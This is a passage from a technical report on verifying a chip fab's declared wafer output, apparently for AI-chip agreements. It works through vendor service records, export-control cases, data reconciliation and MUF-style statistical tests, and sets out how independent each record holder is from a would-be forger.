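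Water meter readings have similar weaknesses. Fabs rinse wafers with purified water, so some of their water use follows production, but their cooling systems also evaporate water, especially in hot weather. Recycling can also change a fab's intake from the water company without changing how much water it uses. For example, a fab that raises its recycling rate from 50% to 55% cuts its intake by 10%. If it also made 10% more wafers, and all its water use varied with output, the meter would show 1% less water. The examiner therefore needs a record of the flow through the purification plant as well as the water bill, but that record is held by the fab rather than the utility.

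### What toolmakers record

Service engineers from the toolmaker visit fabs to install, maintain and repair machines. Their reports normally give the date, the tool's serial number, the fault and the parts they replaced, and some include a counter reading. The fab may have a copy, but the toolmaker's copy is more useful because the fab can't edit it.

The examiner can use the counter balance to compare the log with the rise between two counter readings in vendor service reports. A report can also expose specific omissions. If the vendor repaired a tool whose serial number isn't on the fab's equipment list, the fab had an undeclared tool. If an engineer noted the number of a wafer that broke inside a chamber, and the log has no such wafer, the examiner has direct evidence of a missing entry. Reports this detailed are probably uncommon, but one could be more useful than years of electricity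 bills.

Spare parts give a rougher estimate. Suppose a part lasts for about 5,000 wafer passes, and the vendor supplied 26 of them to a group of tools in a year. Those parts would be enough for about 130,000 passes. If the log shows 118,000, the fab may have hidden some, but an average part life of about 4,540 passes would also explain the difference. Two or three unused parts would explain it too, so the examiner should count the unused parts first.

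Bills based on usage are more precise. The vendor needs a usage figure to calculate them and has a financial reason to get it right. Cymer, for example, offered a service called OnPulse for its lithography lasers. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse laser-life program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes remote monitoring around the clock, savings per pulse each year, and running costs that rise and fall with wafer production. Photonics Online (2015) still described costs that "scale directly with wafer production".

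Such a bill could reveal the discrepancy in the earlier lithography example, where the tool's counter rose by 240,000 passes but the log accounted for only 225,000. At 60,000 pulses per pass, the vendor would charge for 14.4 billion pulses, while the log would account for 13.5 billion. Even if the fab had reset its own wafer counter, the bill would still include the other 900 million pulses.

The examiner needs the recipes and the contract as well as the invoices to do this calculation. If the price per pulse falls every year, a constant bill could mean rising production. A minimum charge would hide changes in production during quiet months. When Cymer launched the service, *OnPulse Support Service* (2007) presented a single charge for parts and labour as a way to end confusing parts transactions. So the invoices may not list individual parts, although the engineers' reports probably do.

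### What vendors can see and what they may disclose

Remote monitoring can show a vendor much more than an occasional visit can. Photonics Online describes Cymer's SmartPulse, which captured data from the light source in real time for each exposed field on a wafer. A vendor could use data that detailed to tell when the lithography tool was exposing wafers and roughly how many it exposed.

The independence of this copy depends on where the data goes first. A patent in the Canadian Patents Database describes a system in which a server at the fab collects data from all the lasers and stores it in raw or summary form. A second server then makes the data available to authorised people over a network. A fab that controlled the first server might be able to alter the data before anyone outside saw it. If the laser reported directly to its maker, the fab would have to interfere with the laser or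 its connection.

Vendors often know a tool's condition but not what it was making. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing*, a manager at the test-equipment maker Teradyne ranks chip test data as the most closely guarded, followed by data on how the fab processes its wafers, with equipment health data perhaps the least protected. This helps an examiner who wants to count passes, but is less helpful for detecting relabelling, which requires the recipes and test results that fabs are most reluctant to share.

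Fabs may also not know what data their vendors have seen. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026) summarises a presentation by NY CREATES, a semiconductor research organisation in New York. The speakers warned that vendors often need elevated access to maintain tools, that they frequently have more than necessary, and that fabs can see only part of what vendors do with it. A forger at such a fab can't be sure of finding every copy of the data, because a vendor may have one. But someone with a vendor's account could also use that access to change the records on a tool, so the examiner should ask for the account's history.

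Contracts will usually prevent a vendor from handing over a customer's data unless the fab consents or a court or treaty requires disclosure. The examiner can make disclosure easier by asking for a narrow set of facts, such as the counter reading and date from each visit to 20 listed tools. The vendor could provide these without revealing recipes, faults or product names. If the fab uses another company's platform to connect vendors to its tools, that company may have a record of when each vendor connected, even if it kept none of the data.

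### Service cut off by export controls

Vendor records are likely to be poorest for some of the fabs that most interest export-control officials. In October 2022, after the United States introduced broad new controls, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research reportedly suspended support for tools at YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. Tools can keep running during such a suspension while the vendor's reports stop.

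Licensing can also slow the supply of parts. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) gives the example of SMIC, a large Chinese contract chipmaker. SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, and many still operate. Since December 2020, suppliers have needed a licence to send SMIC anything that falls under US export rules, which can include spare parts for those tools.

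A fab in this position may repair its own tools, hire a local company or buy used parts. The original vendor will then have no serial numbers or counter readings for the period. An examiner shouldn't treat that gap as suspicious in itself, since the fab didn't choose it. The fab's own maintenance records and the local companies' invoices become more important.

Licence applications are a partial substitute. Applied Materials applied for more than 100 licences for shipments to SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, according to BIS. Each application gives a government a dated record of what the vendor hoped to ship, but the examiner would need delivery papers to find out what arrived.

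### The Applied Materials case

The BIS order also shows that an investigator can reconstruct shipments in detail from a supplier's files. It covers 54 shipments and two attempted shipments of equipment for ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon. Applied Materials had partly built the equipment in Massachusetts, finished it in South Korea and shipped it to SMIC without the required licences. The company wrongly believed that the work in South Korea made the equipment foreign. It admitted the conduct and agreed to pay about $252.5 million, twice the value of the equipment. BIS (2026) called this its second-highest penalty ever.

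The evidence described in the order is mainly internal e-mails, customer orders, shipping papers and licence applications. Labels on the shipping containers listed SMIC as the customer and China as the destination. Investigators did not need service reports or pulse counts because the case was about where tools went, not how many wafers they processed. The case is evidence that purchase and delivery records can survive for years and support a penalty. The first completed shipment was in March 2021, almost five years before the settlement, and one of the attempted shipments was in November 2020.

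An examiner at a fab would most immediately use such records to check the equipment list. The case also shows why one country's customs data may be incomplete. The main modules went through South Korea, while the enclosure and the part that loads the wafers came from Singapore. An examiner who looked only at direct exports from the United States would have missed all 54.

The settlement should produce more records of this kind, because it requires Applied Materials to audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and its transfers within the country, for 2026 and 2027. The audit reports are due in July 2027 and July 2028. They will help establish which tools a fab received, but only a counter reading or a usage bill can show how much the fab used them.

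### How the sources compare

The next table includes records from both inside and outside the fab. Its last column estimates the smallest hidden output, as a share of declared output, that each source might reveal on its own. The percentages are rough judgements based on the worked examples, and they assume that the records are complete and that the examiner can reliably convert them into output.

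| Source | Who holds it | Time resolution | Smallest hidden output it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool messages and trace data | Fab | Seconds | One wafer |
| Run numbers | Fab | Each run | One wafer, or one batch in a furnace |
| Tool counters | Fab, sometimes the vendor | Between two readings | A few percent on one tool |
| Blank wafer purchases | Supplier and fab | Between stock counts | 2% to 3%, or one wafer if the supplier listed engraved codes |
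| Photoresist, gases and slurry | Suppliers and fab | Between stock counts | 5% to 25% |
| Electricity | Utility | Hours for recent years, months for older ones | 6% to 20% |
| Water | Utility | Usually months | 10% or more |
| Vendor visit reports | Vendor, often also the fab | Day of the visit | One wafer if the report names it, otherwise a few percent |
| Remote monitoring data | Vendor, sometimes through the fab's server | Seconds to days | A few percent, or less if it covers each wafer |
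| Usage-based bills | Vendor and fab | Billing period | A few percent on one tool |
| Packaging company's receipts | Packaging company | Day of delivery | One wafer, if it went to that company |

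## Combining the checks into one statistical test

A photoresist invoice or an electricity bill can't reveal a few percent of hidden output on its own. An examiner can learn more by combining several such records, because their random errors partly cancel. Chemical engineers and nuclear inspectors have methods for combining imprecise measurements. All the numbers in the fab example below are assumptions.

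### Four estimates of one fab's output

Suppose a fab declares 300,000 wafers in a year but makes 330,000, which is 10% more. The examiner estimates output separately from tool counters, photoresist purchases, electricity use and service parts. Each estimate has a standard error, which is the typical size of its random error. About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true output, and about 95% fall within two.

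| Source | Standard error | Estimated wafers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counters | 2% | 327,000 | +9% |
| Photoresist | 6% | 342,000 | +14% |
| Electricity | 8% | 315,000 | +5% |
| Service parts | 10% | 354,000 | +18% |

The percentages are shares of declared output, and the standard errors include the uncertainty in converting to wafers. The electricity estimate is less than one standard error above the log, which would not be unusual at an honest fab. The counter estimate is 4.5 standard errors above the log, and the other two are each about two above.

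### Adjusting the figures until they agree

Flow meters in a chemical plant have the same problem. What goes into a tank should come out or stay there, but the readings rarely add up exactly. Engineers use data reconciliation to adjust all the measurements as little as possible so that the balances hold. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* traces the field to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson. In a later computer test on a network of 61 flows, the method cut the total error by 42% to 60%.

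"As little as possible" has to take account of precision, because a large change to a rough estimate is easier to believe than the same change to a precise one. The method therefore chooses the adjusted values that make this sum as small as possible:

S = Σ (measured value − adjusted value)² / (standard error)²

This formula applies when the measurements' errors are independent. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, give a general solution for balances that are simple sums and differences:

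x̂ = x − VCᵀ(CVCᵀ)⁻¹(Cx − d)

Here x is the list of measurements and x̂ is the list of adjusted values. V is a table of the squared standard errors and of any errors that measurements share. The balances are written as Cx = d, so Cx − d is the amount by which the measurements miss them. The formula spreads that amount over the measurements, adjusting the less precise ones more.

In the fab example, the log and the four estimates give five figures for the same output. Setting each estimate equal to the log gives four balances. The log also needs a standard error. Shoman (2024) points out in *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for nuclear accounting software, that no measurement except counting is completely accurate. The log is a count, but people make mistakes recording it, so we assume a standard error of 0.5%.

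The adjusted output is then about 302,000 wafers, close to the logged figure because the method assumes that the log is by far the most precise source. To reach that total, the examiner must reduce the counter estimate by 25,000 wafers, more than four times its standard error.

If the figures contain only random errors of the assumed sizes, S should follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per balance. The University of South Carolina's *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* gives a limit of 9.49 for four balances, which random errors would exceed only 5% of the time. In the example, S is 27.4. Random errors would produce a value that high less than once in 50,000 tries, so at least one of the figures or its standard error must be wrong.

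The examiner shouldn't use the adjusted total after a result like this. Greg Stanley and Associates warn that a gross error, such as a broken meter or an undetected leak, can make the adjusted values worse than the raw ones. Here, the counters' 327,000 is much closer to the true output than the adjusted 302,000.

### Finding the figure that doesn't fit

The chi-square test can't identify the wrong figure. For that, the examiner can compare each figure with the weighted average of the others:

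z = (figure − average of the others) / standard error of the difference

This is equivalent to what Tamhane and Mah call the measurement test. An honest set of five figures gives five chances for a false alarm, so the limit has to be higher than for one. They set the chance of exceeding the limit in each direction at

½ × [1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)]

where α is the false-alarm rate for the whole set and n is the number of figures. With five figures and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit for z is 2.57 instead of 1.96. The examiner can also remove each figure in turn and calculate S again. With four figures left, there are three balances and the limit for S is 7.81.

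| Figure | z, ignoring its sign | S without this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Production log | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Tool counters | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Photoresist | 2.2 | 22.4 |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 27.1 |
| Service parts | 1.7 | 24.4 |

Both the log and the counters exceed the limit for z because they are the two most precise figures and they contradict each other. The log is more likely to be wrong, because removing it leaves four estimates that agree well, while removing the counters leaves figures that still conflict. The evidence is not overwhelming, since random errors alone would push S to 9.0 or higher about 3% of the time.

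Tamhane and Mah work through a similar problem with two streams entering a process unit and two leaving it. Using separate balances for three chemicals, they found z values of 2.73 and 2.62 for two of the streams, above the limit of 2.49. When they used only the total flow balance, z was 0.625 for all four streams. That test didn't detect an error, and even if it had, it couldn't have shown which stream was wrong. Similarly, an examiner with only the log and one estimate can find that they disagree, but needs a third source to tell which is wrong.

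Other industries use these methods too. *Bad Data Analysis*, which documents software for power grids, describes the same pair of tests, one to check whether any measurements are bad and the other to identify and remove the bad ones.

A forger can exploit the weight the tests give to precise sources. Suppose the fab lowers its tool counters until they match the log exactly. S for all five figures falls to 9.0, just below the limit of 9.49, so the fab passes. If the examiner leaves out the counters, S is still 9.0 but the limit drops to 7.81, so the fab fails. The examiner should therefore run the test both with and without the sources the fab could have altered.

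### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use a simpler balance. U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the official formula:

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of material expected from the records minus the amount found in a physical count. At Aldermaston, MUF was −0.29 tonnes of plutonium, meaning the stockpile was 0.29 tonnes larger than expected from the records.

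The Department of Energy distinguishes between places that handle separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, and places that handle bulk material, such as powders and liquids. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for items, and any other figure is a reason to investigate. Some MUF is normal for bulk material because every weighing and sampling has an error. A fab handles both, so a discrepancy of one wafer needs an explanation, but a discrepancy of ten litres of photoresist may not.

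Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh write in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)* that inspectors' conclusions have to state the limits of accuracy of the amounts. For bulk material, inspectors therefore need the standard error of MUF as well as MUF itself.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* shows how to calculate the standard error. For each delivery, removal or stock count, the inspector multiplies the amount by its percentage error and squares the result. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares. If the same biased gauge measures both the opening and the closing stock, much of its error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, a gauge that reads 3% too high would overstate two stocks of 2,000 litres by 60 litres each, so the balance would be unaffected.

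### Checking for false data

MUF alone offers little protection against falsified data, because the plant's operator supplies most of the measurements. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those measurements. Inspectors measure a sample of items themselves and compare each result with the operator's. They also average the differences and multiply by the total number of items to get the D statistic. A large difference on a single item may expose a false entry, and a large D may expose many small falsifications.

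Measuring more items reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which affect every measurement in the same direction. Suppose each tool counter at the fab has a random error of 6%, and all of them also share an error of 1.7% because the fab logs too few test wafers. The average of 36 counters then has a standard error of about 2%:

√(6²/36 + 1.7²) = 2.0

Reading 360 counters instead would reduce it only to about 1.7%.

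An inspector who takes a sample also has to consider how a forger would distribute the false data. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* explains that falsification increases the spread of the results, so a detection probability calculated for honest data can be far too high. Suppose a fab runs all its hidden wafers through four of its 40 lithography tools, and the inspector reads ten counters chosen at random. The inspector has a 30% chance of missing all four tools, however accurate the counters are. If a forger could have concentrated the hidden wafers on a few tools, it is safer to read every counter in the group.

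### How much hidden output the tests would catch

Any of these tests needs a limit above which the examiner raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the chance that an honest log exceeds the limit, and the detection probability is the chance that a false one does. Raising the limit reduces both. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that looks only for hidden output has its limit at 1.645 standard errors. To be caught 95% of the time, the hidden output has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that, or about 3.3 in total:

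smallest hidden output caught 95% of the time = 3.3 × standard error

Burr and colleagues use the same multiple for plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, so the standard error can be at most about 2.4 kilograms. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies the same principle to radiation measurements, where the false-alarm and detection probabilities together determine how strong the evidence must be.

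Large plants struggle to meet a fixed detection goal because their errors grow with the amount they handle. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, the standard error is 80 kilograms, and a loss must reach about 260 kilograms to be caught 95% of the time. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA couldn't meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

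To apply the rule to the fab, the examiner first combines the residuals into one estimate of hidden output. The usual method is a weighted average, in which each source's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) gives the formula for the combined standard error:

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

For all four sources, treating the log as an exact count, this is

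1 / √(1/2² + 1/6² + 1/8² + 1/10²) = 1.8%

The standard error of the average is 4.3% without the counters, which the fab could have altered. The formula uses only the sources' assumed standard errors, so it gives the same result whether the sources agree or contradict each other. The examiner should therefore check their agreement with the chi-square test before averaging them.

| Sources | Combined standard error | Alarm limit | Chance of catching 10% hidden output | Smallest hidden output caught 95% of the time |
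|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.8% | 3.0% | Over 99% | About 6% |
| Photoresist, electricity and parts | 4.3% | 7.1% | About 75% | About 14% |
| The same three with a shared error of 5% | 6.6% | 10.9% | About 45% | About 22% |

Photoresist, the best of the three weaker sources, would catch the hidden 10% only about half the time on its own. Combining all three raises this to about 75% if their errors are independent. But adding them to the counters reduces the standard error only from 2% to 1.8%, so if the counters are trustworthy, the other sources are more useful for checking them than for making the estimate more precise.

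The average is also better than the chi-square test at finding hidden output. A chi-square test of the same three sources against the log would catch the hidden 10% only about 47% of the time, because it also tests for estimates that are too low or that disagree with each other. The chi-square test may work better than the average for falsifications that affect the sources differently, such as relabelling, which might raise photoresist use without changing the use of service parts.

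Even with the best result in the table, 6 percent of 300,000 wafers could go undetected. That is 18,000 wafers, or 540,000 chips at 30 working chips per wafer, enough to fill 54 data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

Passing a test with a large standard error is therefore weak evidence of honesty. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, its calculations of how much uranium-235 its highly enriched uranium should contain had an uncertainty (two standard errors) of 526 kilograms. According to Göttsche in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories*, the discrepancy was less than a fifth of that, and in 1993 the IAEA found the declaration consistent with the production history. But the IAEA couldn't strictly rule out that South Africa had made more than it declared. Inspectors accounted for all the material only after several more years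 of measuring waste.

### Errors that several sources share

The last row of the table allows for an error that affects three sources at once. Suppose the fab made a larger share of chips with many layers than the examiner assumed. The average wafer would then have used more photoresist and electricity and worn out more parts, so all three estimates of the number of wafers would be too high. Averaging them wouldn't remove the error.

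Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, shows how to include such an error. The independent errors shrink in the average as before, and the shared error is added in full afterwards. With a shared error of 5%:

√(4.3² + 5²) = 6.6%

Adding sources with the same shared error can never bring the total error below 5%. Another source as good as the electricity estimate would raise the chance of catching the hidden 10% only from 45% to 48%. If the examiner instead learned enough about the product mix to cut the shared error to 2%, the chance would rise to 67%. Time spent on recipes and mask records may therefore be more useful than looking for another utility bill.

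Ignoring a shared error also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The three sources in the example put hidden output at 12.1% on average. If their errors were independent, that result would be about 45 times as probable at a fab hiding 10% as at an honest one. With the shared error, it is only about five times as probable.

Researchers sometimes knowingly treat related measurements as independent. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) reconstruct a reactor's history from the ratios of isotopes in its waste. They use Bayesian inference, which starts from what the examiner already believes and updates it with each measurement. They assume a 10% error for every ratio and treat the ratios as independent, though they acknowledge that the ratios aren't strictly independent. The method worked well on simulated waste. In a real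 inspection, the examiner would have to justify both assumptions, because they affect how certain the result appears.

It might seem safest to assume that sources share all their errors. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, warn that this is not always cautious. The combined standard error of photoresist at 6% and service parts at 10% depends on the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they move exactly together:

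| Correlation | Combined standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the parts estimate adds nothing. Above that, the formula uses the difference between the two estimates to work out their common error and subtract it. At a correlation of 1, it gives a standard error of zero, which is not credible. A better approach is to try a range of plausible correlations and report the largest standard error.

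### Too many tests

A fab with 200 tools has 200 counter balances to check each month. Checking each one at a 5% false-alarm rate for 12 months takes 2,400 tests. An honest fab would fail about 120 of them, so an examiner who picked out the worst five could make it look guilty.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but makes each test less sensitive. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in 2,400 tests at 5%, the limit has to rise from 1.645 to about 4.1 standard errors. Hidden output on a single tool would then have to reach 5.7 standard errors, instead of 3.3, to be caught 95% of the time.

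The examiner can also count the alarms. If the tests are independent, an honest fab should have about 120, and rarely more than about 140. Suppose hidden wafers raise every tool's residual by only 0.3 standard errors, far too little to see on one tool. The expected number of alarms is then about 214, which would be hard to explain by chance. But tools that share an error will raise false alarms together, so the examiner first has to measure how much the count varies at fabs known to be honest.

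The examiner and the fab should agree on the tests and limits before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the examiner could keep trying tests until one fails, and the fab could argue for a higher limit after failing. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes that treaty negotiators fix the test, its limit and the measuring time in advance when verifying nuclear warheads. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) uses a form of the chi-square test to detect tampering with radiation detectors, and suggests that such a simple test may be easier to negotiate into a treaty than machine-learning methods that might perform better.

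### Small falsifications over a long time

Checking more often can reduce the chance of catching a forger. Sandia National Laboratories describe a result by Avenhaus and Jaech for losses spread over many periods. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test is a single balance over the whole time. Splitting it into shorter periods or smaller areas doesn't improve the detection probability and may reduce it.

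For the three weaker sources at the fab, for example, a standard error of 4.3% for the year means about 15% for a single month if their errors are independent from month to month. The next table compares one yearly test with 12 monthly tests whose limits keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Hidden output | Caught by the yearly test | Caught by the monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 wafers, spread evenly over the year | 75% | 26% |
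| 12,500 wafers, all in one month | 25% | 77% |

Monthly tests are much better at detecting a short burst of falsification, and they show when it happened. An examiner who doesn't know the pattern of falsification can run both kinds of test and split the 5% false-alarm rate between them.

A fab could also hide a little every year. Suppose it hides 2% and the examiner has all four sources, with a standard error of 1.8%. A one-year test catches this only 29% of the time. Adding up the residuals over five years raises the chance to 79% if each year's errors are independent, but they may not be, because the same wrong assumption about test wafers could affect every year. If one percentage point of the standard error comes from errors that are the same every year, the five-year chance falls to 50%, and adding more years could never raise it above 64%.

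A simple total works less well if the falsification began partway through the period, because the honest years dilute it. A cumulative sum, or cusum, deals with this by starting again from zero whenever the evidence runs out. Auburn University's *INSY 7330-6* describes cusum charts as mainly a way to detect gradual shifts in a manufacturing process. In nuclear accounting, Shoman recommends a closely related method, Page's trend test, when the pattern of loss is unknown. One version is:

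new score = old score + this year's residual in standard errors − 0.5

If the result is negative, the score returns to zero. With five years of data and independent errors, an alarm limit of 3 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%.

| Year | Residual, in standard errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

None of these years would fail a test on its own, because every residual is below 1.645. The score exceeds the limit in the fifth year.

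Successive residuals are often correlated because one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so a miscount of that stock shifts the two years' residuals in opposite directions. Shoman describes a standard calculation that removes this correlation before Page's test.

A well-informed forger would hide the most wafers when the records are least precise, for example in a year when the fab introduced new products and replaced its meters. If errors are independent from year to year, the hardest pattern to detect hides four times as much output in a year with twice the standard error. Shoman notes that the plain running total is the best test against this pattern, so an examiner should calculate it alongside Page's test.

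## Judging how independent the sources are

Statistical tests detect falsification through disagreement between records, but a forger who controls every record can make them all agree. Five matching sources are then no better evidence than one. The examiner therefore has to ask who could have changed each record, and whether there is at least one that the forger could not have changed.

### How a forger can satisfy every test

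Power-grid operators face the same problem. Their software rejects meter readings that are inconsistent with the others, but *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) describes false readings that pass this check.

The same algebra applies to a fab if each record rises in proportion to output:

m = hx + e

Here m is the figure in the record, x is the true number of wafers, h is how much the figure rises for each wafer, and e is a random error. If each wafer visits the lithography tools five times, h is 5 for the tools' counters. For the log and for purchases of blank wafers, h is 1.

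To hide c wafers, the forger lowers every record by hc:

m − hc = h(x − c) + e

The right-hand side is what an honest fab that made x − c wafers would have recorded, including the random error. Every residual is unchanged, so a more sensitive test doesn't help. Bi and Zhang cite an experiment in which false data shifted an estimate in modern grid software by more than 50% without setting off the alarm.

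A single unaltered record will disagree with the falsified ones if it depends on the hidden output. Suppose a fab makes 330,000 wafers and declares 300,000. It can alter its log and its tool counters, but not the invoices from its blank-wafer supplier. The table leaves out test wafers and random errors.

| Record | Who controls it | True figure | Figure the examiner sees | Output it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
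| Production log | Fab | 330,000 wafers | 300,000 wafers | 300,000 |
| Lithography counters | Fab | 1,650,000 passes | 1,500,000 passes | 300,000 |
| Blank wafer invoices | Supplier | 330,000 wafers | 330,000 wafers | 330,000 |

The log and the counters agree perfectly, but the invoices differ from them by 30,000 wafers. If the supplier had also changed its invoices, all three sources would agree perfectly.

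The examiner shouldn't settle the disagreement by majority vote, because two of the three records support the false figure. *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (2016) shows that, in one class of systems, false readings can be corrected if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. A fab controls most of the records about itself, so a vote would usually favour its version. It is safer to count the organisations that would have had to falsify something, which makes the log and 200 tool counters in the same building one source.

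### Which records to secure first

Bi and Zhang prove that protecting a set of meters makes a quantity safe from undetectable falsification only if those meters would be enough to calculate it on their own. One protected record can therefore protect one unknown, such as total output. Relabelling involves at least two unknowns, the number of AI wafers (A) and the number of ordinary ones (B). If an AI wafer visits the most advanced lithography tools 20 times and an ordinary one 12 times, then:

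blank wafers used = A + B

lithography passes = 20A + 12B

Relabelling AI wafers as ordinary ones doesn't change the total number of blanks, but an examiner who also has a protected count of lithography passes can work out how many of each were made. For example, if an AI wafer takes 20 passes and an ordinary one takes 12, then 60,000 blanks and 1,000,000 passes mean 35,000 AI wafers and 25,000 ordinary ones. A log that lists 34,500 and 25,500 accounts for only 996,000 passes. The gap is just 0.4%, so the pass count would have to be very accurate to reveal it. A count from cleaning tools that both products visit 12 times would add nothing, because it is always 12 times the number of blanks.

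Protecting every unknown in a power grid is expensive because there may be several hundred of them. Bi and Zhang therefore look for the cheapest set of meters that protects the most important unknowns. They also warn that an operator who secures meters in a random order may leave many unknowns open to attack until the work is nearly complete. An examiner with limited time should likewise begin with the records that determine the number of AI wafers.

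The examiner should probably start with invoices for blank wafers, because every processed wafer begins as a blank. Next, the examiner needs a record that differs between products, such as a toolmaker's usage bills for advanced lithography or a packaging company's receipts. The examiner should get these records directly from the companies that hold them, since the fab could alter any copy that passes through it.

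The conversion factor h should also come from a source independent of the fab. In the earlier lithography example, the toolmaker billed for 14.4 billion laser pulses, which meant 240,000 passes at 60,000 pulses each. If the fab supplies the recipe and gives 64,000 pulses per pass, the same genuine bill implies 225,000 passes, which matches the fab's log and hides the other 15,000. The examiner should get the number of pulses per pass from the toolmaker or measure it on the tool. Similarly, a blank wafer balance depends on stock counts, and an auditor whom the fab chose and paid had a reason not to check them closely.

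### Different instruments with the same owner

Records can be physically independent of each other and still all depend on the same owner. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) used old records to work out when a Norwegian research reactor was running during one week in 2010. At full power, the coolant left the core 6.15°C warmer than it entered, and one radiation detector produced a current of 16.5 microamps. A paper chart recorded the temperatures, a digital recorder stored the current every 20 seconds, and operators wrote the values in a logbook at least once an hour.

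These instruments measure different physical quantities, so a fault in one doesn't affect the other. Reistad and colleagues point out that this helps to check whether the data is authentic. To hide a few hours of operation, someone would have had to forge a chart, a digital file and a handwritten page that all agreed. That would be much harder than editing one database, but a single organisation held all three records.

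A large volume of records doesn't make them independent evidence. In June 2008 North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of records to support its plutonium declaration, all of them from the party whose declaration was in question. The United States proposed giving experts full access to records, including originals, but according to Reistad and colleagues, little is publicly known about the outcome.

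### Ranking the record holders

The next table ranks the holders of a fab's records from least to most independent. The last two columns give a rough judgement of whether an examiner can treat each holder as separate from the forger.

| Record holder | How a forger could influence it | Separate if the company is the suspect? | Separate if the state is the suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab | Direct control | No | No |
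| Parent and sister companies | Common ownership | No | No |
| Domestic suppliers, packaging companies and utilities | Contracts, personal ties, government orders | Usually | No |
| Local offices of foreign companies | Local law, pressure on local staff | Yes | Doubtful |
| Foreign suppliers and toolmakers with records abroad | Threat of lost business | Yes | Yes |

Engineers who protect control systems measure this with the security index. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of components an attacker must compromise to falsify a given one without any chance of detection. If protected sensors make such an attack impossible, the index is undefined. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, use the index as a guide to how likely an attack is, because an attack that needs fewer components is easier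 to carry out.

For a fab, it makes more sense to count organisations than components. A forger who has to match only the log and the tool counters needs the cooperation of one organisation, the fab itself. Checking the blank wafer supplier's records as well raises the number to two, and checking the electricity company's raises it to three, although the meter is too imprecise to reveal small amounts of hidden output. Each extra organisation adds people who could refuse, make a mistake or talk.

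A supplier can help the fab by withholding records or by forging them. In *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, Kessler (2004) models an auditor who colludes with the company under audit, and finds that more frequent audits are useful only if the auditor can forge evidence rather than just conceal it. Suppliers aren't auditors, but the result suggests a similar approach. If a supplier refuses to produce its invoices, asking again is unlikely to help, and the examiner should look for another copy, such as a customs entry. If the supplier might have forged them, it is worth checking more of them against delivery notes and bank payments.

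Foreign companies also have their own interests. A toolmaker that earns a large share of its revenue from one customer won't want to embarrass that customer, and one that broke export rules has a reason to hide its shipments.

### When the state is the suspect

A government that wants to hide chips can give orders to the fab, its domestic suppliers, the electricity company and the customs service. One party then controls all their records, so a forger needs to compromise only one organisation. Anand and colleagues describe the worst case for a control system, in which an attacker knows the system fully and can change both the commands and the sensor readings. Such an attack is provably undetectable. A state with complete control of a fab and all the companies it deals with would be in much the same position as this attacker.

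In practice, the government's control has limits. The exporting country has its own customs entry for each imported tool or shipment of wafers, and the government cannot alter a foreign supplier's old invoices. It would also have had to start falsifying records early, because an examiner might already hold a backup or a bill that predates the falsification.

A false account that involves a fab, its suppliers and a utility needs more people to keep quiet than one that involves only the fab's database administrators. Baker and colleagues, writing about data centres, list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the ways to verify an AI agreement. They consider the first two relatively simple and say they have precedents, but are unsure whether they would work because so much depends on the accomplices. A government can also punish people who talk, so silence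 from the staff is weak evidence of honesty.

### Domestic tools and materials in China

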